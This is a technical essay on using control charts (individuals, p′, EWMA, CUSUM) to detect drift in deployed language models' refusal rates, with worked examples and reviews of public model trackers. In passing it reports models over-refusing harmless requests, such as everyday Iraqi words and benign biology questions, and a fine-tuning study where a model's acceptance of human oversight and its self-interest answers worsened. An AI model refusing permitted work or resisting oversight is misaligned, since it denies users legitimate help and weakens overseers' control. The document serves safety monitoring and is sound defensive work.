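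Counting failed calls as refusals makes the failures nearly invisible on a refusal-rate chart. If a tenth of the calls fail at random, a refusal rate of 94.75 percent rises only to 95.3 percent, whereas an over-refusal rate of 5 percent would jump to 14.5 percent. The rule can also hide a real problem with the model. If 30 percent of the calls had failed on day 25, about 12 of the 17 answers to harmful requests would have remained, and the chart would have shown an ordinary reading of 94 percent instead of a signal. If failures were counted as answers instead, a tenth of the calls failing would lower the refusal rate to about 85 percent and set off an alarm about the model when the fault was in the network.

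Some empty replies are refusals rather than technical faults. When Alseelawi and Aljumaily retried empty replies up to twice with a larger token allowance, Claude Fable 5 still returned nothing for seven questions about everyday Iraqi words, such as the words for "now" and "good". The status field sent with each reply recorded a refusal on cybersecurity grounds, so anyone who looked only at the text would have missed that the model was refusing harmless questions. Alseelawi and Aljumaily also withdrew two published runs whose near-zero scores on one half of the benchmark turned out to be caused by infrastructure failures. Checking the status field and retrying the question together separate most refusals from technical faults.

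Retrying can bias the reading. When Kaplan's reasoning model ran out of tokens, he discarded the attempt and asked again, up to three times. A later experiment suggested that discarding these attempts had hidden part of the change he was looking for, because the longest deliberations seemed to show more of it. The unmodified model almost never ran out of tokens, while a version fine-tuned on entirely correct medical advice did so at least once on 30 percent of the questions. Counting failed attempts requires no judge and can reveal that a model has changed, so the count is worth charting separately.

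### Wheeler, Woodall and Laney on proportions

When a team drops failed calls, one day may have 200 labels and the next 160. Unlike an individuals chart, a p-chart widens its limits on days with fewer labels. Shewhart had to take the spread from a formula when he devised the p-chart because, according to a later column in Quality Digest, nobody was yet using moving ranges to measure it.

Wheeler (2011), in *What About p-Charts?*, sees little reason to keep using p-charts for percentages. A percentage is one value per period, like any other single reading, so an individuals chart can use the moving ranges to measure its variation, whatever the cause. He accepts the p-chart for people who know enough to tell when their data should be binomial. For everyone else who works with counts, he considers the individuals chart the only safe choice.

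One of Wheeler's readers, who uses p-charts to check for falsified data, defended them with a story about a factory. The reported percentage of defective goods always lay between 8 and 10, while the p-chart limits were 4 and 15. The mismatch revealed that an inspector was making up the figures because he believed management would close the plant if defects ever passed 10 percent. Wheeler, who credits the story to David Chambers, added that the inspector stayed above 8 percent to keep his own job. The same check would flag the refusal rates in the worked example, since all twenty lie between 93.0 and 96.5. Sending the same requests in every run is enough to explain that narrow spread, but a server that returned stored copies of old answers would also narrow it, and that is worth ruling out.

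Another reader objected that limits from moving ranges depend on the order of the readings. They do, and the effect can be large. Sorting the twenty baseline readings from lowest to highest would cut the average moving range from 1.00 to 0.18 and put the limits at 94.3 and 95.2. Other readers answered that the chart is meant to depend on order. A refusal rate that climbed steadily for twenty days would not be stable, and narrow limits would rightly show that.

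The more serious reservation is that a chart with limits based on moving ranges can treat a findable cause as ordinary variation. Zwetsloot and colleagues, including Woodall, who had discussed the question in 2017, write that charting proportions as individual readings works well if the variation between them reflects only common causes and sampling error. Suppose the provider serves a stricter version of the model on odd days, so that the baseline readings are two points higher on those days and two points lower on the others. The average moving range rises to 4.26, and the limits widen to 83.4 and 106.1. A p-chart would also miss the cause, because every reading would still fall between its limits of 90.0 and 99.5.

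The switching would be visible in the labels for individual requests. If eight requests account for the four-point gap, treating the requests as independent gives a sigma of about 1.1 points, compared with 3.8 from the moving ranges. A discrepancy that large needs investigating before anyone uses the limits.

David Laney, a statistician and quality engineer, combined the two charts. As Laney, in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, explains, he was concerned with very large samples, where the p-chart's limits hug the mean while the points scatter far outside them. His p′-chart first converts each reading to a z-value, its distance from the mean divided by the binomial standard deviation for that day's n. The average moving range of the z-values, divided by 1.128, gives a correction factor called sigma z. The limits are then

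p ± 3 × √[p(1 − p)/n] × sigma z.

Laney's chart becomes a p-chart if the data are binomial, because sigma z is then about 1, and is identical to the individuals chart if every day has the same number of requests. Laney wrote about data that vary more than the binomial formula predicts, but Minitab's *overdispersion and underdispersion* and *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* both recommend the chart for data that vary less, as refusal rates from a fixed test do.

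In the worked example, sigma z is 0.56. The limits are still 92.1 and 97.4 percent with all 200 labels, but they widen to 91.8 and 97.7 with 160 labels and to 91.0 and 98.5 with 100. Adjusting the limits makes little difference unless many labels are missing, and it relies on two assumptions. The first is that all of the variation shrinks as the test gets larger, although differences between days don't. The second is that the missing requests are a random selection. If a filter blocked 40 requests that the model always refuses and the script dropped them, the average refusal rate on the other 160 would be 93.4 percent, 1.3 points lower, with no change in the model. Rerunning the failed requests is better than adjusting the limits for them.

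### What an overall score conceals

Averaging several safety tests into one reading can hide changes in individual tests. In a preliminary experiment, Kaplan fine-tuned a model on harmful medical advice and tested it on seven kinds of behaviour. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, so it showed no significant change. Yet the self-interest score fell by about 18 points and the score for accepting human oversight by about 16, though the second drop was only borderline significant. Averaging in the other five kinds of behaviour diluted these drops. A new set of questions confirmed the fall in self-interest, but it was smaller, at 12 points, as one would expect when a result is first picked out for its size.

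Each separate score needs enough questions of its own. Kaplan calculates the smallest change that a single comparison would detect four times out of five, which is 2.8 times the comparison's standard error. With 30 self-interest questions in six wordings, this change was about 3 points for a model that gave the aligned answer 95 percent of the time, and between 6.5 and 11 points for less consistent models. With his 35 harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. By the same rule, the smallest detectable change between two single readings of the worked test would be about 3.5 points. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many questions.

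The refusal rate and the over-refusal rate should never share a chart, because a good model keeps the first high and the second low. Weidener and colleagues found that refusals of harmless biology requests rose from 33.3 percent with Claude Opus 4.6 to 76.6 percent with Opus 4.7. Both versions refused every request with the greatest potential for misuse, so a chart of those refusals would have stayed at 100 percent while the model became far less useful to biologists. The refusal rate for all requests together rose from 75.0 to 90.9 percent, which a safety team could easily have mistaken for an improvement.

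Combining the refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests into one number hides some changes, and a different formula hides different ones. Suppose a test has equal numbers of each kind of request. If the refusal rate falls by 4 percentage points on harmful requests and rises by 4 on harmless ones, the share of all requests refused stays the same. The share handled correctly would fall in that case, but it would stay the same if both refusal rates rose by 4 points.

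Written reasoning can hide a change even when every behaviour has its own score. Kaplan compared training on advice that was three-quarters harmful with training on entirely correct advice. The gap in self-interest was 30 points with reasoning off, but only 1.2 points, within the noise, with it on. In a further experiment, only 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before it was finished, reduced the gap from 21 points to 5. Kaplan tested two small open models, only one of which reasons, so it isn't known whether larger ones behave the same way. A company that offers its model with and without reasoning should run the test in both modes and keep a separate chart for each.

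## How often the chart errs and how fast it detects a shift

Every control chart eventually gives a false alarm, and a company that keeps a separate chart for each test and each reasoning mode will get more of them. The usual measure of how often a chart signals is the average run length (ARL), the mean number of readings until a signal. A "run" here is a series of readings, not an execution of the test. The ARL should be long while the model is unchanged and short once it has changed.

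If the readings are independent and normally distributed, and the limits lie exactly three sigma from the true mean, an unchanged model has a 0.27 percent chance each day of producing a reading outside the limits. The mean wait for such a false alarm is one divided by that daily chance, or 370 days. If the mean drops by one sigma, it lies two sigma above the lower limit, so the daily chance of a reading outside the limits rises to 2.3 percent and the mean wait falls to 44 days.

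In the worked example the mean is 94.75 percent and sigma is 0.89 points. The last column of the table again assumes 100,000 harmful requests a day.

| True refusal rate (%) | Drop in sigma | Daily chance of a signal | Mean days to a signal | Extra harmful answers by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94.75 | none | 0.27% | 370 | none |
| 93.86 | 1 | 2.3% | 44 | 39,000 |
| 92.98 | 2 | 16% | 6.3 | 11,000 |
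| 92.09 | 3 | 50% | 2.0 | 5,300 |

The smallest drop does the most harm because it goes unnoticed for so long. This is the main reason to add a chart that combines each new reading with earlier ones.

These figures are for the individuals chart alone. Adding the moving-range chart would produce more false alarms, and skewed readings would also change the figures. Readings from a 200-request test move in steps of half a percentage point, which changes the figures slightly. For example, if all the variation comes from 13 requests that the model refuses half the time, the exact mean wait between false alarms is 293 days.

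The time to a false alarm or a detection varies widely around its mean. With exact limits, one chart in ten gives its first false alarm within 39 days, half do so within 257, and one in ten goes more than 850 days without one. A false alarm in the second month is therefore weak evidence that the limits are wrong. The chart detects half of all one-sigma drops within about 30 days, but takes 100 days or more to detect one in ten.

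A team may care more about these probabilities than about the mean run length. In *Percentile-based control chart design*, Faraz, Saniga and Montgomery choose limits so that the run length exceeds a desired value with a stated probability. With three-sigma limits, the chance of a false alarm in the first 90 days is 22 percent. Limits at 3.25 sigma would reduce it to 10 percent.

### What a short baseline does to the false-alarm rate

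The company doesn't know the true mean or sigma. It has estimates from twenty readings, and the estimate of sigma from m baseline readings has a standard error of roughly

sigma × √(0.83/(m − 1)).

For 20 readings, this is 21 percent. The exact variances in *Order-Induced Variance in the Moving-Range Sigma Estimator* (Karl, 2026) give 13 percent for 50 readings and 9 percent for 100.

A 20 percent error in the estimate of sigma greatly changes how often false alarms occur, because the limits lie in the tails of the normal distribution. If the estimate is 20 percent too low, the limits lie 2.4 true sigmas from the mean and false alarms come every 61 days on average. If it is 20 percent too high, they come every 3,140 days, or about eight and a half years, but the chart takes 18 days on average to detect a two-sigma drop that the chart with the low estimate detects in three. About a third of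 20-reading baselines give an estimate that is off by more than 20 percent. An error in the mean matters much less, and a typical one shortens the average time between false alarms from 370 days to about 300.

Quesenberry (1992), in *On the Sample Size Problem for X and X Shewhart Control Charts*, simulated a baseline of normal readings, computed limits from its average moving range, and then drew new readings until one fell outside the limits. He repeated this many times for each baseline length.

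| Baseline readings | Mean readings to a false alarm | Standard deviation | Mean readings to detect one sigma | Two sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,106 | 8,923 | 91 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 574 | 1,218 | 60 | 7.2 |
| 300 | 428 | 561 | 47 | 6.5 |
| 2,000 | 379 | 398 | 45 | 6.4 |
| Limits known exactly | 370 | 370 | 44 | 6.3 |

A short baseline makes false alarms more frequent. With a baseline of 20 readings, the chance that a new reading from an unchanged model falls outside the limits is about 1.1 percent, averaged over all possible baselines, which is four times the intended rate. The mean number of readings before a false alarm can misleadingly suggest the opposite, because a few charts with very wide limits run almost forever and raise the mean, while many others signal too soon.

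This is why Bischak and Trietsch (2007), in *The rate of false signals in X-bar control charts with estimated limits*, call the ARL confusing for such charts and prefer the rate of false signals. Correcting the limits to return the mean ARL to its target can make matters worse for an unlucky team. Goedhart, Schoonhoven and Does (2016), in *Correction factors for Shewhart and control charts to achieve desired unconditional ARL*, found that with small samples the correction can be negative, which narrows the limits to offset the few very long run lengths.

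Quesenberry recommended at least 300 readings. *On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed Conditional Performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020) objects that this number makes charts behave well on average, which doesn't help a team that has only one baseline. Even with 300 readings, the standard error of sigma is 5 percent. Underestimating sigma by that much gives a false alarm every 220 days on average, and overestimating it by that much gives one every 630 days. Saleh, Mahmoud and colleagues (2015) concluded that no realistic baseline is long enough to give confidence that a chart's own ARL is near the target.

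The argument matters little in practice for deployed models. Collecting 300 daily readings takes ten months, and the ChatGPT models described earlier changed within two or three months. A team that waits for 300 readings from one unchanged model may never start monitoring.

### Starting with 15 to 30 readings

In *How Much Data Do I Need?*, Wheeler measures the information in a baseline of k single readings as 0.62(k − 1) degrees of freedom. Below 10 degrees of freedom, or about 17 readings, he calls the limits soft and recomputes them as data arrive. He considers them solidified by 30 to 40 degrees of freedom, which takes 50 to 65 readings on an individuals chart. He argues that even with soft limits, only the points close to a limit are in doubt.

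Day 25 of the worked example is such a point. Its reading of 91.5 is 0.59 points below the lower limit, and the limit itself is uncertain by about that much. The reading still deserves an investigation, but it isn't enough on its own to justify announcing that the model has changed. A reading of 89 would have been much stronger evidence, because it is about 3.1 points below the limit.

Manuals differ on the minimum number of readings. CRAN's *Number of points required*, part of the documentation for an NHS charting package, quotes one handbook that recommends 20 to 30 readings and another that accepts five or six. The package calls its early limits "trial" limits, revises them with each new reading, and fixes them at 12 readings. The standard error of sigma is then still 27 percent, so the limits on a refusal-rate chart should stay provisional for longer. Revising them continually is also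 risky, because a slow decline in refusals would lower the limits. It is safer to recompute them at a few planned points, such as after 30 and 60 readings, and to check for a trend first.

On a refusal test, the labels for individual requests give a second and sometimes much more precise estimate of sigma. If all the variation comes from 13 requests, each as likely to be refused as answered, twenty days of labels determine sigma to within about 1 percent, compared with 21 percent for the moving ranges. The label estimate leaves out any differences between days, so it is best used as a minimum. If the moving ranges give 0.6 and the labels give 0.9, the limits are probably too narrow by chance, and the team should use 0.9.

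Without such records, a team can widen the limits. Does and colleagues favour limits that give at least a chosen ARL with high probability, such as 90 or 95 percent. For single readings this amounts to a tolerance interval, a range that contains a stated share of a population with stated confidence. A short baseline makes these limits wide. To be 90 percent sure of an ARL of at least 370 after 20 readings, the company would need limits at about 4.2 estimated sigmas, near 91.0 and 98.5 percent. If its estimate of sigma were right, a two-sigma drop would then take about two months to detect instead of six days. Requiring an ARL of only at least 100 would narrow the limits to about 3.6 sigma and shorten the delay to two and a half weeks. For a safety metric in its first weeks, a few extra false alarms seem better than slower detection.

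### Many charts at once

A company with ten tests, each run with reasoning on and off, has 20 charts. If the charts are independent and their limits exact, they give 20 × 0.0027 = 0.054 false alarms a day, or one about every 18 days. If each chart's limits come from only 20 baseline readings, the false-alarm rate averages 1.1 percent, which gives one false alarm every four or five days. Most of these will come from the few charts whose limits happen to be too narrow, so a chart that keeps signalling without a cause needs new limits before anyone concludes that the model has changed.

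Frequent testing has the same effect as many charts. One metric read every hour reaches 370 readings in 15 days.

The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of charts. To get one false alarm a year from all 20 charts together, each needs limits at 3.82 sigma. A two-sigma drop in one metric then takes 29 days to detect instead of 6.3. Zwetsloot and colleagues suggest ranking signals so that teams attend to the critical ones first, which suits safety tests better. A team could keep three-sigma limits on tests for the gravest harms and widen the limits on the others.

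Metrics that share a judge or a server tend to move together. This doesn't change the expected number of false alarms, but it concentrates them on fewer days. With 20 independent charts, two or more false alarms would fall on the same day about once in two years, so simultaneous signals suggest a shared cause, often in the test equipment.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, counted the false alarms from five drift detectors in continuous monitoring. These detectors compare a model's inputs, not its safety scores, with a reference set. Singh simulated 30-day periods using about 30,000 records from an income data set with 14 features. Each day's data were a random sample of the same records, so every alarm was false. Singh varied the sample from 50 to 500 records a day and repeated each simulation five times.

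The population stability index (PSI), which compares how a feature's values spread over ten bins, gave the worst results. It raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 with 100, on 12.2 with 150 and on 1.6 with 200. It raised none with 300 or more. The alarm threshold was 0.2 throughout, but chance alone gives each feature an index of roughly nine divided by the number of records. This is 0.045 with 200 records, but 0.18 with 50, which is already close to the threshold.

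Singh's figures for the statistical tests are harder to trust. A test with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent should raise false alarms on about 1.5 days in 30, but none of the three tests averaged more than 0.6. The counts are also identical with and without a Bonferroni correction, although Singh credits the correction with reducing them substantially. Perhaps the software applied a correction in both cases. Maximum mean discrepancy, one of the three tests, had one of the lowest false-alarm counts but detected none of the drift that Singh introduced by shifting people's ages by 5 to 20 years. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test took an average of 2.0 days to detect the 20-year shift and 7.4 days to detect the 5-year shift.

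The PSI result also applies to any rule that ignores the size of the test. If a team investigates whenever a refusal rate is two points below its average, the worked test of 200 requests gives a false alarm about every 83 days. A test with 50 requests of the same mix has twice the sigma and gives a false alarm every eight days.

### Setting the limits by their costs

Xie writes an alarm as the first time that a detection statistic passes a threshold b, with b chosen to control false alarms. On the individuals chart the statistic is the latest reading's distance from the centre line, and b need not be three sigma. Zwetsloot and colleagues note that most research assumes an in-control ARL of 200 or 370, and they want the figure to come from the costs of false and missed alarms instead. For the worked example, the choices look like this:

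| Limits in sigma | False alarms a year | Days to detect a drop of 0.9 points | 1.8 points | 2.7 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 | 6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | 4.5 | 15 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 44 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| 3.5 | 0.2 | 161 | 15 | 3.2 |

Suppose the model suffers one real drop of 1.8 points a year. Narrowing the limits from 3 to 2.5 sigma adds 3.5 false alarms a year and detects the drop three days sooner. This is worthwhile if avoiding a day of undetected trouble is worth more than about 1.2 investigations. In the service with 100,000 harmful requests, such a day means nearly 1,800 extra harmful answers, which few safety teams would accept to save an engineer an afternoon's work. Narrowing further to 2 sigma adds another 12 false alarms a year and detects the drop just over a day sooner, so avoiding a day of undetected trouble would have to be worth about ten investigations. If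 real drops come only once in five years, both break-even points are five times as high.

This calculation doesn't account for staff losing patience with false alarms. If they start to ignore the chart, as Does and colleagues warn, the delay of 2 or 3 days becomes indefinite.

The two limits can be at different distances from the centre. If the company is mainly worried about a fall in refusals and tracks over-refusal on a separate chart, it could put the lower limit at 2.5 sigma and the upper one at 3.5. It would detect a 1.8-point fall in 3.2 days, the same as with both limits at 2.5 sigma, but with 2.4 false alarms a year instead of 4.5.

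With 200 requests, the company can adjust the lower limit only by whole requests. Limits at 2 and 2.5 sigma both trigger an investigation when the model answers 15 harmful requests, while a limit at 3 sigma triggers one at 16 and a limit at 3.5 sigma at 17. It may be simplest to discuss the decision as a choice between these counts.

Wider limits are sometimes right because, as Zwetsloot and colleagues point out, not every detectable change matters in practice. They note that the advice to widen limits for this reason dates from the 1950s. If the company has promised a refusal rate of 85 percent, it may not want an alert when the rate falls from 94.75 to 93.9 percent. Zwetsloot and colleagues also describe a chart of dengue-related mosquito counts with its ARL set in calendar time, at ten years between false signals whether the data were yearly or monthly.

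### What more requests buy

A larger test improves detection without adding false alarms. If sampling noise is the only variation between days, quadrupling the number of requests while keeping the same mix halves sigma. With 800 requests, a drop of 0.89 points is two sigma instead of one, and the chart detects it in an average of 6.3 days instead of 44. With 1,800 requests, detection takes an average of two days. The daily cost of testing rises in proportion to the number of requests.

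Differences between days limit how much extra requests can speed up detection. If those differences have a standard deviation of half a point, the same drop takes on average about 60 days to detect with 200 requests and 21 with 800. No number of requests would bring the average below nine days. Once adding requests barely shortens the delay, the money is better spent on finding out why the days differ.

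The extra requests also have to be ones whose answers could change. Adding 600 blatant requests that the model refuses before and after any likely update would cut sigma to a quarter, but it would also cut the drop to a quarter, so the chart would detect the drop no sooner.

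## Detecting small and gradual shifts

The individuals chart is slow to detect small drops because it compares each reading with the limits separately. A refusal rate of 93.5 percent has the same effect on the chart whether it follows a normal day or a week of low ones. Suppose the next eight days after the worked example's baseline, which had a mean of 94.75 and a sigma of 0.89, go like this:

| New day | Refusal rate (%) | Readings in a row below 94.75 | EWMA | CUSUM |
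|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.5 | 1 | 94.50 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 94.0 | 2 | 94.40 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 93.0 | 3 | 94.12 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 94.0 | 4 | 94.10 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 93.5 | 5 | 93.98 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 93.0 | 6 | 93.78 (signal) | 4.8 (signal) |
| 7 | 94.0 | 7 | 93.83 | 5.1 |
| 8 | 93.5 | 8 (signal) | 93.76 | 5.9 |

The individuals chart never signals, because its lower limit is 92.09 and no reading was below 93.0. The moving-range chart doesn't signal either. Yet the model answered 103 of 1,600 harmful requests, compared with an expected 84, and every reading was below the mean. Runs rules, EWMA charts and CUSUM charts can detect this drop because they combine each reading with earlier ones.

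### Rules on runs

The simplest addition is to treat eight readings in a row on the same side of the centre line as a signal. If the model hasn't changed, each reading is equally likely to fall on either side, so the chance that any particular eight all fall on the same side is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128. Because stretches of eight readings overlap, the mean wait for the first such run is 2⁸ − 1 = 255 days.

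Adding this rule to the three-sigma limits cuts the ARL of an unchanged model from 370 days to 153, which means 2.4 false alarms a year instead of one, but it also cuts the average time to detect a one-sigma drop from 44 days to 15. Some manuals require nine in a row, which lengthens the time between false alarms to 217 days.

Each added rule causes more false alarms. One common rule signals when two of three consecutive readings lie more than two sigma from the centre on the same side, and another when four of five lie more than one sigma away on the same side. When both are used with the control limits and the run-of-eight rule, a false alarm occurs every 92 days on average.

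A rule that signals after six readings in a row have moved in the same direction hardly helps to detect a gradual decline. If the refusal rate falls by 0.1 points a day, the chance that one reading is lower than the last rises only from 50 to 53 percent, because the daily noise is much larger than the decline.

### The EWMA chart

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) combines all the readings so far, with less weight on older ones. If x_t is the reading on day t and w is a weight between 0 and 1, the average is

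z_t = w × x_t + (1 − w) × z_(t−1),

starting from the baseline mean. With w = 0.2, the first value in the table is 0.2 × 93.5 + 0.8 × 94.75 = 94.50. Today's reading counts for 20 percent of the average and yesterday's for 16 percent. The last ten readings together account for 89 percent.

An average varies less than single readings do, so its limits can be narrower. If the readings are independent, the variance of z is sigma² times the sum of the squared weights, which approaches w/(2 − w). The three-sigma limits are therefore

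mean ± 3 × sigma × √[w/(2 − w)].

For w = 0.2 the square root is exactly one third, so the limits lie one sigma from the mean, at 93.86 and 95.64. The sixth average, 93.78, is below the lower limit. (The exact limits are narrower in the first few days, before the sum of squared weights has built up, but they give the same first signal here.)

The choice of the weight w depends on the size of the drop that matters. If the limits are set so that false alarms come every 500 days, a weight of 0.05 detects a half-sigma drop in 29 days on average and a two-sigma drop in 5.2. A weight of 0.4 takes 71 days for the half-sigma drop and 3.5 for the two-sigma drop. With a weight of 1, the EWMA chart is an individuals chart.

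### The CUSUM chart

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the shortfalls below the baseline mean, after subtracting a small allowance k from each:

C_t = max(0, C_(t−1) + (94.75 − x_t) − k).

The chart signals when the sum exceeds a threshold h. A second, similar sum tracks rises. The allowance k is usually half the drop to be detected, or 0.445 points for a one-sigma drop. With h at five sigma, or 4.45 points, the sum passes the threshold on the sixth day. While the model is unchanged, the allowance pulls the sum back towards zero, so a few low readings don't keep adding up.

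The allowance has a basis in probability. If the readings are normally distributed, (94.75 − x_t − k)/sigma is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a reading's likelihood after a one-sigma drop to its likelihood before the drop. The chart adds up this evidence for a one-sigma drop and resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, which happens when the evidence favours no change. At a threshold of five sigma, the readings since some starting day are about 150 times as likely with the drop as without it.

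*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains that no method with a given ARL has the shortest expected delay for every possible time of change. Lorden therefore compared methods by their worst-case expected delay. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey, states that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by this criterion but also calls the criterion pessimistic. The result applies to the size of drop the chart was designed to detect, and a team rarely knows how large the next drop will be.

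The table compares the mean number of days to a signal, assuming the readings are normal and independent and the baseline is known exactly. The EWMA and CUSUM charts use the settings above.

| Chart | No change | Drop of 0.45 points | 0.89 | 1.78 | 2.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 370 | 155 | 44 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Individuals with run of eight | 153 | 44 | 15 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| EWMA | 560 | 44 | 11 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
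| CUSUM | 465 | 38 | 10 | 4.0 | 2.6 |

On these figures, the run rule detects a one-sigma drop more slowly than the EWMA chart and gives more than three times as many false alarms. Its advantage is that anyone can apply it by hand. The individuals chart detects the largest drops slightly faster, so it makes sense to keep it alongside an EWMA or CUSUM chart. Together, the individuals and EWMA charts give at most about 1.6 false alarms a year.

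The EWMA and CUSUM charts, which accumulate information across readings, also detect gradual declines sooner than the individuals chart. If the refusal rate fell by 0.1 points a day without noise, the EWMA chart would signal on day 13, the CUSUM chart on day 14 and the individuals chart on day 27. With noise, every chart typically signals earlier.

These charts need a more accurate baseline mean than the individuals chart does. With 20 readings, the estimated mean is typically off by 0.2 points, or nearly a quarter of a sigma. An error of a quarter of a sigma does only modest harm on the individuals chart, but it cuts the CUSUM chart's mean time between false alarms from 465 days to 139, because the sum adds the same error every day. An early CUSUM signal may therefore mean only that the baseline was slightly too high. With 60 readings, the typical error falls to 0.13 sigma.

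The settings also have to suit the model. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini to detect declining quality within long conversations. When the researchers applied it unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, it detected 6 and 1 of 18 declining conversations, respectively, within 33 turns. This was partly because quality began to fall on the first turn, which left no stable period to use as a baseline, a problem that no choice of k and h can fix.

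### AI Stupid Level

The website AI Stupid Level repeatedly tests commercial models on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. It looks for lasting declines with the Page-Hinkley test, a close relative of the CUSUM. According to AI Stupid Level's *How we test AI models and detect drift*, each detector computes

m_t = m_(t−1) + (running mean − x_t − δ)

and signals when m_t has risen more than λ above its lowest value so far. Measuring from the lowest value has the same effect as resetting a CUSUM at zero, so δ plays the part of k, and λ that of h. On a 100-point scale, δ is 1 point. The threshold λ is 30 points for coding and reasoning. For tool use it is 50 points, and the statistic must stay above it for three daily runs. A detector needs ten daily results before it can signal.

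AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* explains that the detectors use daily medians because a threshold on single runs either fires constantly or misses real declines. The operators chose δ and λ by testing values on past scores.

A threshold of 30 points is very cautious. The median model's reasoning score has a day-to-day standard deviation of 2.0 points, so the threshold is 15 sigma, compared with 5 in the worked example. A lasting drop of d points adds about d − 1 points a day toward the threshold, so a 3-point drop should take about 15 days to detect and a 5-point drop seven or eight.

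The operators measured the detector's errors by running it on simulated stable scores and then on scores with a lasting drop, 400 times for each combination. The table gives the share of drops detected within 30 days and the median delay.

| Daily standard deviation | 3-point drop | 5-point drop | 10-point drop | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 91%, 18 days | 100%, 8 days | 100%, 3 days | none in 44,000 days |
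| 3 | 88%, 15 days | 100%, 7 days | 100%, 3 days | one in about 4,400 days |
| 5 | 84%, 11 days | 98%, 5 days | 99%, 2 days | one in about 180 days |

Few monitoring services publish figures this useful, but these are for a single detector, and the site had 75 in November 2026, three for each of 25 models. If all 75 had a standard deviation of 5, the site would have a false alarm every two or three days. Tool-use scores have a stricter rule because they vary by 3.9 points for the median model, but in simulations that rule catches fewer than half of 3-point drops within 30 days.

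The site says that its detectors will miss lasting drops of about 2 points or less. The running mean adds a further limitation, because it includes the readings after the drop and so moves towards the new level. If there were N stable days before a drop of d points, and no noise, the statistic could never rise above roughly

N × (d ln d − d + 1) points.

After ten stable days, a 3-point drop can raise the detector's statistic to at most 13 points, less than half the threshold of 30. A drop of that size can reach the threshold only after about 23 stable days. The simulated detection rates therefore don't apply to a detector that has just become active.

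These settings would be useless for the refusal rates in the worked example. The new readings average 1.2 points below the baseline, which exceeds the allowance by only 0.2. Within four days, the running mean would move far enough toward them to eliminate that excess. A team that uses the Page-Hinkley test should choose δ and λ to suit its own sigma.

The site has a faster check for sudden collapses, in which every model attempts two short coding problems twice an hour. The check compares scores from the last 6 and 24 hours with those from the previous seven days, and raises an incident if the average has fallen at least 12 points and a t-test gives p below 0.01. When the operators replayed past scores with an artificial fall from 100 to 50, the check caught all 22 cases, with a median delay of four hours. Until September 2026, the site counted any 10 percent fall in the 24-hour average as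 an incident, without testing for significance. The operators have since retracted all 446 incidents from that period.

On 8 November 2026, none of the 75 detectors had an active signal. This is decent evidence against a recent large, lasting decline in the tested abilities, but it doesn't rule out a fall of a point or two.

### MarginLab

MarginLab tests Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 50 programming tasks a day. In late January 2026 its tracker showed a statistically significant fall of about 4 points over the past month, according to a forum discussion copied by frontpage. The threshold for a single day was 14 points, so a one-day fall of 8 points was not significant.

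The difference comes from the number of results. With 50 tasks and a success rate near one half, the binomial formula gives a 95 percent margin of about 14 points for one day. With a month's 1,500 results, the margin is 2.5 points. If the tasks are the same every day, the real margins are probably narrower, as with a fixed refusal test. A fall of 4 points is a little over half of one day's standard deviation. A three-sigma individuals chart would take more than four months on average to detect it, and an EWMA or CUSUM chart would take about a month.

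One participant in the discussion called the daily threshold meaningless and wanted the monthly figure to be the default. That seems too harsh, since a 14-point threshold can still catch a collapse within a day. A co-author of SWE-bench, the benchmark family the tasks come from, recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Five runs would produce as many results in a day as MarginLab collects in a month, but would not average out any differences between days.

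Running 300 tasks five times a day would also cost $3,000 to $4,500 a day at API prices, based on the tracker maker's estimate of $100 to $150 for the 50 daily tasks. The project avoided API prices by using a $200 monthly subscription. In a Hacker News thread, the maker agreed that the daily intervals were too wide to be very useful and said that weekly totals were more sensitive. Accumulating results over several weeks costs nothing extra, but it takes longer to detect a shift.

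Both trackers mainly measure capability, not safety. AI Stupid Level has 18 adversarial safety probes, but it sends each model only one every four hours, and the results don't count toward any leaderboard score. Six answers a day are too few for a useful daily refusal rate, which would move in steps of about 17 percentage points. When a model declines a harmless coding task, the site leaves that task out of the score. A model could therefore become much more willing to answer harmful requests without changing either tracker's main figures. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) notes more generally that a metric poorly matched to the actual change may have almost no power to detect it.

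### Limiting the chance of any false alarm

With an ARL of 370 days, the individuals chart has a 63 percent chance of giving at least one false alarm in a year. Kuhn, Mandjes and Taimre (2018) warn in *Practical Aspects of False Alarm Control for Change Point Detection* that setting the ARL does not generally control this chance. A regulator who would suspend a service after an alarm may want a stronger guarantee, such as at most a 5 percent chance that an unchanged model ever triggers one. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines a valid monitor by this kind of guarantee, with no limit on how long the monitoring lasts.

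If the period is fixed, a team can apply the Bonferroni correction to its planned reviews instead of its charts, as *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) does. The correction works even if the reviews are not independent. For a 5 percent chance of a false alarm over 365 daily reviews, it sets the limits at about 3.8 sigma, and a one-sigma drop then takes more than a year to detect on average. Reviewing the average of each week's seven readings instead cuts this to about four weeks, because there are only 52 reviews and the average varies much less than a single reading. A CUSUM chart gives roughly the same protection against false alarms if its threshold is raised from 5 to 7.7 sigma, which increases its average delay from 10 days to 16. All three calculations assume normally distributed readings and a known baseline, and the CUSUM figure also assumes independent readings.

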